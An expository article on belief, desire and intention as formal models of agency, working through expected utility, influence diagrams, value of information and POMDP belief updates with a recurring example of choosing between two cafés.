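# Belief, desire and intention as a formal model of agents acting under incomplete knowledge

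## What do beliefs, desires and intentions explain?

People usually explain someone's actions by what that person believes, wants and intends. Philosophers call this folk psychology. Decision theory has a formal version, in which probabilities represent beliefs, numbers called utilities represent desires, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities.

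Suppose Ana walks past an open café to one farther away because she prefers the coffee there and thinks the place is open. Her desire and belief together explain the walk, but neither explains it alone. She would have no reason to go to the far café if she thought it was shut or didn't care about its coffee. In conversation, people often mention only one of the two ("she thinks it's open") because the listener can supply the other.

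The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes folk psychology as the everyday way of making sense of intentional actions in mental terms, and notes that moral, legal, educational and clinical practices are thought to rest on it. Many philosophers hold that the practice is itself a theory, which posits hidden causes of behaviour much as a science does. Their main rivals think that people understand others by simulating them. The two sides disagree about how people understand one another, but both are trying to account for the same pattern of explanation, which the formal model borrows.

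### Belief, desire and intention

To believe something is to take it to be so, and to desire something is to want it to be so. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, retells the standard illustration of the difference, which comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical, but if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, which is supposed to fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's, which the world has to change to fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses this "direction of fit" to sort many more attitudes, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

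Philosophers disagree about what the direction of fit metaphor means. *A State of Besire* (2021) reports a proposal by Michael Smith, on which a belief tends to disappear when the believer perceives that it is false, while a desire for the same thing tends to persist. Others describe the contrast in terms of what each attitude ought to do, and a belief that survives plain evidence against it does seem to be a problem for Smith's proposal. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject both kinds of account. The formal model has its own version of the contrast, which does not depend on how this debate is settled. If Ana reaches the far café and finds the door locked, her probability that it is open drops to 0, but the value she puts on a cup of its coffee does not change.

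An intention is a commitment to an end or a course of action, one that persists and shapes later reasoning. Ana may want to sit in both cafés this morning, but once she has settled on the near one, she stops comparing them and starts thinking about which street to take. Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state an intention is. *We Need a Shared Understanding*, a set of notes on the philosophy of behavioural science, lists some of the positions. David Velleman holds that an intention is a belief about the future, Neil Sinhababu that it is a pair of a belief and a desire, and Michael Bratman that it is distinct from both and belongs to a plan. Some philosophers deny that intentions are mental states at all. The disagreement matters for the mathematics because the standard formula for rational choice represents belief and desire but not intention.

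### Why yes-or-no attitudes are not enough

Before Ana sets out, she does not know whether the far café is open, but the near one certainly is. She values the near café's coffee at 6 and the walk there at −1, for a total of 5. She values the far café's coffee at 10 and the walk there at −2, so going there is worth 8 if it is open and −2 if it is closed.

Now suppose that Ana has only plain beliefs and plain wants. She wants good coffee, would rather not walk for nothing, and believes neither that the far café is open nor that it is closed. These beliefs and wants do not determine where she should go. Ranking the outcomes does not help much either. From best to worst, they are finding the far café open, going to the near café, and finding the far café closed. The ranking would be the same if the far café's coffee were worth 100 to her, and then even a modest chance of getting it would justify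 the walk.

Crude labels can also mislead. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, describes a wild mushroom that is either delicious or deadly. If outcomes are labelled only "good" or "bad", eating the mushroom could be good or bad, while leaving it means going hungry, which is certainly bad. Eating it looks better because the labels don't show that death is much worse than hunger.

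The formal model puts numbers on both beliefs and desires. A belief is the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world, from 0 (certainly not so) to 1 (certainly so), and her probabilities for all the possible states add up to 1. A utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. It doesn't have to be selfish, and it covers everything that motivates her, including moral principles as well as appetites. A person who turns down a fourth slice of cake may therefore be resisting a craving without acting against her utilities.

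The expected utility of an action is then the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by the probability of the state in which it would come about:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is the action, *s* runs over the possible states, P(*s*) is the agent's probability for a state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state. On this model, a rational agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility. In the mushroom case, a good meal has a utility of +1, hunger −1 and death −100, and the agent's probability that the mushroom is safe is 0.8. Eating therefore has an expected utility of −19.2, and going hungry has −1.

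Let *p* be Ana's probability that the far café is open. Going there has an expected utility of 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2. She starts with *p* = 0.6, which gives 4. The near café gives 5, so she should go there unless *p* rises above 0.7. The word "expected" is a little misleading, since going to the far café would actually give her either 8 or −2, never 4.

Simpler rules than this average can ignore probabilities that matter. If Ana assumed whatever is most likely, she would go to the far café, because it is more likely open than closed and 8 is more than 5, but she would give no weight to the four chances in ten of a wasted walk. If she avoided the worst case, she would go to the near café, even if she were 99.9 per cent sure that the far one was open. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a harsher example. A hundred sheep have drunk from a contaminated well and will die without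 an antidote, and about one sheep in a thousand dies even with it. In the worst possible case, every sheep dies whether or not the farmer treats them, so a farmer who looked only at worst cases would save money by not buying the antidote. Such examples make a good case for weighing every outcome by its probability, but they don't show that expected utility is the only defensible way to do it. For that, decision theorists turn to axioms about preference and belief.

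### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the effects

When Ana sets out, the far café is already either open or closed, but she doesn't know which. A well-known puzzle in the same textbook has this form. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, the water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If the right shaft is blocked, all ten survive. If the wrong one is blocked, all ten drown. If neither is blocked, one dies. When the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, and blocking neither saves nine. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved should therefore block neither, although a rescuer who knew where the miners were would never do that. For this reason, the model bases what an agent should do on her information rather than on the facts.

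The farmer's uncertainty is different. He may know all that anyone could tell him about the flock and the well, and still not know which animals the antidote will fail to save. He is unsure what his action will do. Ana would be in his position if the far café were certainly open but had an unreliable coffee machine that produced a cup only six times in ten. (Say that she pays nothing when it fails.)

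The difference doesn't matter for a single choice. The walk to the café with the bad machine also has an expected utility of 4, and a decision theorist can treat "the machine will work this time" as one more unknown state. The difference does matter once Ana can find something out before she acts. She can telephone to learn whether the café is open, but if the machine fails at random, no call can tell her whether it will work for her. Models of action over time therefore give the two kinds of uncertainty separate probabilities.

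### Three uses of the model

The idea that belief and desire play different roles in action is much older than the formula. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Passion provides the impulse, and reason directs it by finding out what causes what. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey assigned numbers to both belief and desire, and proposed measuring the strength of people's beliefs through their choices. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the belief and desire that give a person's reason for acting also cause the action. In 1987 Bratman added intention as a third attitude alongside belief and desire.

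*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the model's probabilities and utilities to mass and force in Newton's physics, which Newton never defined outright and which get their meaning from the laws they appear in. *We Need a Shared Understanding* sees in this the promise of decision theory for researchers, since a formal framework might give them the agreed notion of belief or desire that everyday talk and philosophy do not. That seems somewhat optimistic, because *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* itself warns that authors mean different things by the probabilities and utilities and often talk past one another. Some of this confusion is easier to sort out by asking what a given author is using the model for.

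One use of beliefs, desires and intentions is to describe how agents work. Davidson's claim about causes concerns this use, and *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (Speaks, 2004) sets out the main argument for it. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Ana might like the far café's coffee and think the place is open, but be walking that way only to avoid her landlord, who is sitting in the near one. It seems we can't say which reason she acted on without saying which one caused the walk. But causation is not sufficient. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be free of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the same movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. They have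 to cause the action "in the right way", and it is hard to spell out what that way is. Expected utility doesn't help with this, because the formula ranks actions without specifying what process, if any, leads from the ranking to the movement.

The model can also guide how people should choose. For this use, we take Ana's beliefs and desires as given and ask what she ought to do in the light of them. Whether she ought to have them is a separate question. Hume went further and held that a desire is never unreasonable in itself. On his view, someone who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no mistake of reasoning. One can use the formula without going as far as Hume, though it applies to such a preference as readily as to any other. Ramsey moved some way from description towards this use in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929. He gave up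 his earlier psychological reading of probability and recast it as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

Finally, the model can describe how an observer makes sense of somebody else. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as rational in order to predict it. ("Intentional" is a technical term here that covers every mental state that is about something, including beliefs and desires.) Dennett (1981) lays out the procedure in *True Believers*. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. The observer begins by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward where necessary. An observer can also predict a thing from its material make-up and the laws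 of physics (the physical stance) or from what it is built to do (the design stance). People use the design stance to know when an alarm clock will ring. Dennett (1971) observed in *Intentional Systems* that the best chess computers of the day had become too complicated to predict in either of these ways, so an opponent did better to ask what the most rational move would be.

At that stage he left open whether the computer really had beliefs. Ten years later he maintained that anything whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer in the fullest sense, though he admitted that he had convinced few people. An observer can use the stance without deciding whether the system really has beliefs.

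The three uses differ most clearly when a prediction fails. Suppose that Ana, with the values given above and a probability of 0.6 that the far café is open, walks past the near one. Someone who offered the model as a description of Ana now has a false prediction and needs a better account of what drives her. Someone who offered it as advice can keep the model and say that she chose badly. An interpreter will suspect that the probability or values attributed to her are wrong. Dennett noted that people whose predictions fail first look for something the other person had not heard or seen, or for a goal they had misjudged, and only later question the person's rationality. Perhaps a friend has told Ana that the far café is open, and her probability has risen above 0.7. Perhaps its coffee is worth 12 to her, in which case 0.6 is already enough. Both explanations fit the same walk, so the interpreter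 has to assume something about either her belief or her desire to infer the other.

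## How can a single choice be written as a decision network?

A decision network, or influence diagram, is a graph that separately represents an agent's beliefs, desires and the information available when the agent chooses. An interpreter can therefore compare explanations of Ana's walk by changing her belief while holding her desire fixed, or her desire while holding her belief fixed. The graph also shows what Ana knew when she chose, which the expected-utility formula leaves implicit.

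### Nodes and edges

The graph has three kinds of node. A chance node represents something the agent does not choose, such as whether the far café is open. A decision node represents a choice, and a utility node represents how much the agent wants the result. By convention, chance nodes are ovals, decision nodes are rectangles and utility nodes are diamonds.

An arrow's meaning depends on the node it points to. In *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, Jern and Kemp propose these networks as a model of how people reason about one another's minds, and distinguish three kinds of arrow, or edge. A causal edge points to a chance node and means that the probabilities there depend on the node at the other end. A value edge points to the utility node and shows what the agent's satisfaction depends on. An information edge, which Jern and Kemp call a "knowledge edge", points to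 a decision node and means that the agent knows the value at the other end when she chooses.

The arrows show only what depends on what, so the network also needs numbers. Each chance node has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The utility node has a table of utilities. The last component is a decision function, a rule that turns expected utilities into a choice.

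| Part of the network | Counterpart in folk psychology | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance node and its probabilities | Belief | Far café open: 0.6; closed: 0.4 |
| Utility node and its table | Desire | Near café: 5; far café: 8 if open, −2 if closed |
| Information edges | What she knows when she chooses | None |
| Decision node | The choice | Near café or far café |
| Decision function | Rationality | Take the option with the highest expected utility |

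In Ana's network, value edges run to her utility from both her choice and the state of the far café. No edge runs from the café's state to her choice, because she cannot see the café from home. Her choice therefore cannot depend on whether the café is open, and she has to act on her belief of 0.6 instead.

The probabilities in the table are Ana's own. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) describes the diagram as representing a single decision maker's beliefs and preferences. A neighbour who has just seen the far café's owner leave for the airport therefore has to keep this fact out of Ana's network when predicting her choice. Otherwise the neighbour will predict what Ana would do if she also knew the owner had left.

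### Ana's choice without and with a telephone call

Once information edges are in the picture, the formula for expected utility needs a small addition. Let *o* be whatever the agent has observed by the time she chooses. Then

EU(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) × U(a, s)

where P(*s* | *o*) is her probability for the state *s* given that observation. If she has observed nothing, this is the formula from before. The maximising decision function, which Jern and Kemp write as σ, gives probability 1 to the action with the highest expected utility and 0 to all the others.

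With no information edge, the far café is still worth 4 to Ana and the near one 5, so under this function she always goes to the near café. Once *p* exceeds 0.7, she always goes to the far one. Real people seldom switch so abruptly, and Jern and Kemp also consider a function that makes the probability of each action proportional to its expected utility. Ana would then choose the near café five times in nine. This rule fails when an expected utility is negative. At *p* = 0.1, for example, the far café is worth −1, and the rule would give it a probability of −1/4. Any such function is an extra assumption, separate from Ana's beliefs and desires.

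Now suppose that Ana telephones the far café before she leaves, and that the answer is always right. In the network, this adds a single information edge from the state of the café to her choice. If she hears that it is open, her probability rises to 1, and she compares 8 with 5 and goes there. If she hears that it is closed, she compares −2 with 5 and goes to the near one. Before she picks up the phone, she gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so the choice as a whole is now worth

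0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

instead of 5. The difference, 1.8, is the value of the information. *12.4 The Value of Information and Control*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines the value of information in general in the same way, as the value of the network with the extra edge minus its value without it. If the call costs Ana less than 1.8 in trouble and time, she should make it.

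The call helps her only when the answer changes her choice. Without it she would go to the near café, so hearing "closed" gains her nothing. Hearing "open", which has probability 0.6, moves her to an option that is better by 3, so the call is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. For any *p* up to 0.7, the call is worth 3*p*. Above that she would have gone to the far café anyway, so the useful answer is "closed" and the call is worth 7(1 − *p*). Its value peaks at 2.1 when *p* is 0.7, because that is where she is closest to choosing differently. At 0.5, where she is most uncertain, the call is worth only 1.5. In this model the value of information is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what she has heard.

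Most information is less reliable than Ana's phone call. In an example from *12.3 Sequential Decisions*, in the same textbook, someone hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to take an umbrella. A causal edge runs from the weather to the forecast and an information edge from the forecast to the decision, but no edge runs from the weather to the decision. The probability of rain is 0.3. A dry day has a utility of 100 without the umbrella and 20 with it, and a wet day has a utility of 0 without it and 70 with it. Someone with no forecast should leave the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of 70. The forecast is "rainy" on 60 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry ones, so hearing it raises the probability of rain to 0.72, and taking the umbrella becomes the better choice. After a forecast of "sunny" or "cloudy", leaving it at home is still better. Following this plan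 gives an expected utility of 77, so the forecast adds 7. Knowing the weather itself would add 21.

### From trees to diagrams

The umbrella problem also shows why decision analysts wanted such a diagram. They had long drawn decisions as trees, with branches in the order the decision maker meets them: first the forecast, then the umbrella, then the weather. A tree in this order needs the probability of rain given each forecast. People can usually supply the reverse, the probability of each forecast given the weather, so somebody has to convert one into the other before using the tree. In a network, people can enter the probabilities they have, and a computer does the conversion. If the decision maker learns something more before choosing, the network needs only one more arrow, whereas the tree's branches have to be reordered.

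Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised the influence diagram in the 1970s and later wrote that it had replaced awkward manipulations of trees (*Influence Diagram Retrospective*, 2005). Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, did not appear in a journal until 2005. Before then, according to Horvitz (*From the Guest Editor…*, 2005), people had to track it down as a 1981 technical report. The paper presents the diagram as a description that computers can work with and that people without technical training can easily understand. Howard and Matheson meant the diagram as a tool for people facing hard decisions of their own. Jern and Kemp later used it to interpret other people's decisions, which requires no change in the mathematics.

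### What a Bayesian network leaves out

A Bayesian network has only chance nodes, each with a table of probabilities. Replacing each decision node with a chance node turns a decision network into a Bayesian one. The new node's table contains the choices that the decision function specifies. Jern and Kemp call this conversion compiling. The compiled network makes the same predictions as the original.

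Their counterexample is a game in which Alice bets on the colour rolled on a die with five red sides and one blue. She gets a reward of 1 if her colour matches the roll, and nothing otherwise. If she bets before the roll, red has an expected utility of 5/6 and blue 1/6, so she bets on red. If she sees the roll first, she bets on the colour that came up. When we compile this second version, Alice's choice becomes a table in which she bets on the colour rolled with probability 1.

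Suppose the organiser then reverses the rule, so that Alice gets the reward for naming the colour that did *not* come up. In the decision network, we change the utility table, which changes the expected utilities, and the decision function selects the other colour. In the compiled network, the same change has no effect on the table for Alice's choice, so the network still predicts that she will match the die. We could correct that table by hand, but we would first have to work out what Alice now has reason to do, and the compiled network no longer contains the means to do that.

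The same problem arises with beliefs. If Alice bets before the roll and learns that the die has five blue sides rather than one, the decision network predicts she will switch to blue, but the compiled network's table still has "red, with probability 1", however we change the die's probabilities. A decision network is in effect a family of Bayesian networks, one for each set of beliefs and desires the agent might have had, and compiling it selects one of them.

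Explanations by reasons have the same advantage over regularities. "She chose red because it had come up and she wanted to match it" implies that Alice would have chosen blue if she had wanted to avoid a match. "She always chooses red when red comes up" predicts her choices equally well as long as the rule stays the same, but it does not imply this. Jern and Kemp make this point about their two networks, of which only the decision network can explain Alice's choice as one she made to get the reward.

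Piergiovanni and Jern (2015), in *Computational principles underlying people's behavior explanations*, use the idea to define what makes a good reason. They treat each possible explanation of a choice as a separate decision network. The more utility the choice brings the agent in that network, the more rational support the explanation provides. In their example, Bob arrives at a meeting and takes the seat closest to one of the people already there. His choice would be explained by his liking this person, but not by his disliking them. The two networks have the same nodes and arrows and differ only in the numbers in the utility table, so the graph alone is not an explanation.

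None of this shows that Alice calculates anything. She may just have a habit of matching the die, in which case the compiled network describes her better, and she will keep matching for a while after the rule changes. Changing the rule might show which description is right, since her choices under the old rule fit both. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Some definitions of intention rely on a similar test.

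The die example is also slightly oversimplified, because its utility table includes a belief. When the organiser reverses the rule, Alice presumably wants the reward as much as before, but her belief about how to get it changes. If nobody tells her about the new rule, she will keep matching. A more careful network would have one chance node for the rule and another for the reward, and only the reward node would point to her utility. The correspondence of chance nodes with belief and utility tables with desire therefore depends on how carefully someone has drawn the network.

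### Several decisions and the no-forgetting assumption

If we also treat whether to telephone as a decision, Ana's network has two decision nodes, one for the call and one for the café. The answer becomes a chance node that depends on the state of the café and on whether she calls. Suppose that calling lowers her utility by 0.5. To find the best plan, we start with the last decision. She should go to the far café if the answer is "open", and to the near one if it is "closed" or she has no answer. Calling is therefore worth 6.8 − 0.5 = 6.3 and not calling is worth 5, so she should call. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for everything she might have learned by the time she acts.

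This calculation assumes that Ana still remembers the answer when she leaves the house. If she had forgotten it, her probability would return to 0.6, she would go to the near café, and she would have lost 0.5 on the call without any benefit. Decision networks normally rule this out with a no-forgetting assumption. The decisions come in a fixed order, and each has information edges from every earlier decision and from everything the agent knew when making those earlier decisions.

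Perfect memory is a strong assumption about people, and it also makes decision problems large. In *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, Lauritzen and Nilsson describe a pig breeder who decides each month whether to inject a pig against a disease. An injection costs 100 kroner, and at the end a healthy pig sells for 1,000 and a sick one for 300. A monthly test detects the disease in 80 per cent of sick pigs and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy ones. Because the test is imperfect, earlier results are worth remembering. But by the third month the breeder has seen three results and made two earlier decisions, which makes 32 possible histories, and a complete policy needs an instruction for each. If the problem ran for a year, there would be more than eight million possible histories by the twelfth month.

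Lauritzen and Nilsson instead drop the assumption and leave out the edges from the past. Their forgetful breeder keeps no records and looks only at the pig's age and its latest test, so each month has only two cases. But we can no longer simply start from the last decision and work backwards. What a positive test in the third month implies about the pig depends on how the breeder treated it earlier, which he no longer remembers, so the best rule for one month depends on the rules for the others. Lauritzen and Nilsson's method improves one month's rule at a time until no single change helps, though changing several rules together might still do better. The same difficulty arises in teams whose members cannot share everything they know, so Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, treat a team as one person with an imperfect memory.

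The breeder who remembers everything faces a small partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent repeatedly acts on imperfect signs of a changing state.

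## How does the model represent acting and learning over time?

Ana's problem becomes a POMDP, like the pig breeder's, once she can stop on the way and look before choosing a café. Suppose she passes a corner where she can see the far café's windows, and stopping to look lowers her reward by 0.5. The lights show with probability 0.9 if the café is open and 0.2 if it is closed, since the staff sometimes leave them on overnight. As before, she sets out believing that the café is open with probability 0.6.

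### The parts of a POMDP

Mathematicians and operations researchers have studied these problems since the 1960s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented this work to artificial intelligence researchers, and most later papers use some version of its definition.

| Part of the POMDP | What it specifies | Counterpart in folk psychology | Ana's case |
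|---|---|---|---|
| States, S | The ways the world might be | What her beliefs are about | Far café open or closed |
| Actions, A | What the agent can do | Her options | Go near, go far, look |
| Transitions, T(s′ \| s, a) | The probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* | Beliefs about what actions bring about | Looking leaves the café as it was |
| Rewards, R(s, a) | The utility gained or lost at one step | Desire | Near 5; far 8 or −2; look −0.5 |
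| Observations, Ω | What the agent might perceive | Perception | Lights or dark |
| Observation probabilities, O(o \| s′, a) | The probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to *s′* | Beliefs about how far to trust appearances | Lights: 0.9 if open, 0.2 if closed |
| Discount, γ | The weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's | Patience | 1 (no discounting) |

The agent also needs a starting belief state, which for Ana is a probability of 0.6 for open and 0.4 for closed. Her problem ends when she goes to either café.

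Without the two rows about observations, the table describes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the current state but may be unsure what her actions will do. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This restricts the agent's desires as well as how the world changes. If Ana dislikes going to the same café two days running, the state has to include where she went yesterday so that the reward can depend on it.

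Belief appears in several rows. Ana has a belief about this café this morning and general beliefs about what walking does and how well lights indicate opening hours. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent's general model is complete and correct, which makes sense for engineers designing a robot, but Ana's model may be wrong. If she thinks the staff never leave the lights on after closing, seeing them on will make her certain that the café is open.

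In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) identify two familiar principles in the POMDP. The "principle of rational belief" connects what an agent perceives to what she believes, and the "principle of rational action" connects her beliefs and desires to what she does. They use the model to study how people interpret one another, but both principles also apply to an agent considered alone.

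The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. A discount below 1 keeps this sum finite when the steps never end. It can represent impatience, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out another reading, on which the agent values all rewards alike and there is a probability of 1 − γ after each step that everything stops.

### The network repeated over time

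A POMDP can be drawn as a decision network that repeats the same small network at every step. Each copy has a chance node for the state, another for the observation, a decision node for the action and a utility node for the reward. Causal edges run from the current state and action to the next state, and from the current action and next state to the next observation. Value edges run from each step's state and action to its reward. The agent's overall utility is the discounted sum of the rewards.

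Information edges run from every earlier observation and action to each decision, as the no-forgetting assumption requires. No information edge runs from a state to a decision. Adding one at every step would make the model an MDP.

These information edges multiply quickly. Baker and colleagues instead draw a belief node at each step. The agent's belief depends on her previous belief and her latest observation, and her action depends on her belief and her desires. The diagram has only one desire node because the agent's desires stay the same while she learns about the world.

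### How an observation changes belief

Replacing the whole past with one belief node requires a rule for getting from the old belief state to the new one. Suppose that the agent's belief state is *b*, she does *a*, and she then observes *o*. For each state *s′* that she might now be in, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) = P(s′ | b, a, o) = P(o | s′, a) × P(s′ | b, a) / P(o | b, a)

The factor P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) is just the observation probability from the table, since what she observes depends only on her action and the state it led to. To find P(*s′* | *b*, *a*), we add up all the ways of arriving in *s′*, weighting each by her old probability for the state it starts from. So

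b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The denominator is the same for every *s′* and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In effect, the agent first predicts where her action has taken her and then corrects the prediction using what she observes.

Looking doesn't change whether the café is open, so Ana only has to make the correction. The café is open and lit with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and closed and lit with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If she sees lights, her probability that it is open rises to 0.54/0.62, or 0.871. If the windows are dark, it falls to 0.06/0.38, or 0.158. The rise is smaller than the fall, partly because she already thought the café was more likely open than not.

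The prediction matters when actions move things. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a row of four squares. It would recognise the third square, which is its goal, but the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If the end of the row blocks its move, it stays put. At first, it assigns a probability of one third to being in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It then tries to move east and does not see the goal.

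The prediction gives the four squares probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3, and scaling up the other probabilities gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the robot tries to go east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot now has good reason to think that it is at the east end, even though it observed the same uninformative-looking square both times. If it had been in square 2, it would probably have reached the goal by now.

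### Why the belief state can replace the past

The update formula uses only the old belief state, the latest action and the latest observation. The probabilities of future states, observations and rewards depend on the past only through the current state, and the belief state already contains all the agent's information about that state. The agent should therefore make the same choices after any two histories that lead to the same belief state. Statisticians call such a summary of the past a *sufficient statistic*.

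This lets the pig breeder summarize each of his millions of possible histories with a single number, the probability that his pig is sick. A policy can then be a rule based on that number and the month, rather than a list of instructions for every history.

An agent needs to track how likely each state is, not just which is most likely. Ana's best guess is "open" whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99, but she has a reason to look only at 0.6. The agent also needs to take earlier observations into account. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would have to do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike.

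The belief state is sufficient only if the states include everything relevant. Suppose that Ana looked at the windows twice, instead of once as in the example here. With only "open" and "closed" as states, the model would treat the second look as independent evidence, and seeing lights both times would raise her probability of "open" to 0.97. But if the staff left the lights on last night, the lights will still be on when she looks again. To account for this, we would have to add whether the lights are on to the state, making four states instead of two.

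The summary also leaves out the agent's earlier decisions, unless they have changed the world. Ana's resolution last night to try the near café has no influence on her this morning, which is one reason it is hard to say whether a policy can stand in for an intention.

### The value of a belief state

The belief state turns a problem with hidden states into one with none. Ana can't see whether the café is open, but the model assumes that she always knows her own probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are belief states. Its solution satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

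V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here *V*(*b*) is the most the agent can expect to gain from belief state *b* onwards, and *b′* is the belief state she will have after doing *a* and observing *o*. The first sum is the expected utility of the action itself, as in a single choice. The second is the average value of the belief states the action may lead to. A policy that picks the action with the highest total at every belief state is optimal.

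An agent cannot raise her expected reward by choosing to believe that things are good, because her beliefs change only by the update rule. Ana would expect a reward of 8 for going to the far café if she were sure it was open, but none of her actions lets her choose to be sure. Kaelbling and colleagues add that when the agent's model of the world is correct, her probabilities match the real chances, so her expected reward is what she will get on average. If her model is wrong, the two can differ. For example, if Ana wrongly thinks that the staff never leave the lights on, she will expect 8 after seeing them but will get 6.71 on average.

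If the number of steps is limited, we can solve the equation by starting with the last step. Once Ana has looked, she can only choose a café, so at belief *b* (her probability that the far café is open) her position is worth either 5 or 10*b* − 2, whichever is greater. After lights, the far café is worth 6.71, so she goes there. After dark windows, it is worth −0.42, and she goes to the near one for 5. She expects lights with probability 0.62, so looking is worth

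−0.5 + 0.62 × 6.71 + 0.38 × 5 = 5.56

Going straight to the near café is worth 5 and going straight to the far one is worth 4. Ana should look.

The same calculation works for any starting belief *b*. With probability 0.9*b* the café is open and lit, and she gets 8. With probability 0.2(1 − *b*) it is closed and lit, and she gets −2. Otherwise the windows are dark and she gets 5. Her expected payoff, minus the cost of looking, is 4.1*b* + 3.1. Comparing this with the other two options divides the values of *b* into three regions.

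| Ana's belief that the far café is open | Best first action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | Go to the near café | 5 |
| Between about 0.46 and 0.86 | Look, then go far if lit and near if dark | 4.1*b* + 3.1 |
| Above about 0.86 | Go to the far café | 10*b* − 2 |

Without the option of looking, the only threshold was at 0.7. Looking is now best in a range on both sides of it. At a belief of 0.4, seeing lights would still change Ana's mind by raising her probability to 0.75, but this would happen too rarely and gain her too little to be worth 0.5.

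Ana's choice also depends on her patience. Suppose her discount is 0.9 rather than 1. Waiting a step while she looks then reduces the value of what she gains afterwards from 6.06 to 5.45. Subtracting 0.5 for the look leaves only 4.95, so she should go straight to the near café.

### Why the value function is made of straight lines

Ana has six plans. She can go straight to either café, or she can look first and then follow one of four rules for where to go if the windows are lit and where to go if they are dark. Two of these rules send her to one café whatever she sees, which leaves her 0.5 worse off than going there directly. For example, she gets 4.5 if she looks and then goes to the near café regardless. A third rule, going far if the windows are dark and near if they are lit, is worth 5.9*b* − 1.1 and is never the best. The table shows the other three plans.

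Each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against *b*, because it is an average of what the plan yields if the café is open and if it is closed, weighted by Ana's belief. *V* is the highest of these lines at each point. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this holds for any POMDP with finitely many states, actions, observations and steps. With more than two states, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, but the value function is still piecewise linear and convex, so it never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points.

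Convexity reflects the value that Ana loses by being uncertain. Her position would be worth 5 if she knew that the far café was closed and 8 if she knew that it was open. A straight line between these two points passes through 6.8 at a belief of 0.6 that the café is open, which is what her choice was worth with a free and perfectly reliable telephone call. With only the view from the corner, her choice is worth 5.56, so she should now pay at most the difference, 1.24, for the call.

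### Looking without a desire to know

Ana gets no reward for knowing anything. Looking reduces her reward by 0.5, and it is worth doing only because it helps her choose better afterwards. In a POMDP, an agent may gather information without any separate desire for it. As Kaelbling and colleagues note, the model does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the world, since most do some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, and one that drives into a wall also learns that it has reached a dead end.

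*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) tests a planner on a problem in which two agents cross a map scattered with good and bad rocks. The agents gain 10 for sampling a good rock, lose 10 for sampling a bad one, and gain 10 for leaving the map at the far side. They can also check a rock with an unreliable sensor, which earns no reward in itself. On a map with 20 rocks, the agents sampled 90 per cent of the good ones and 2 per cent of the bad ones. They could hardly have been so selective without the sensor.

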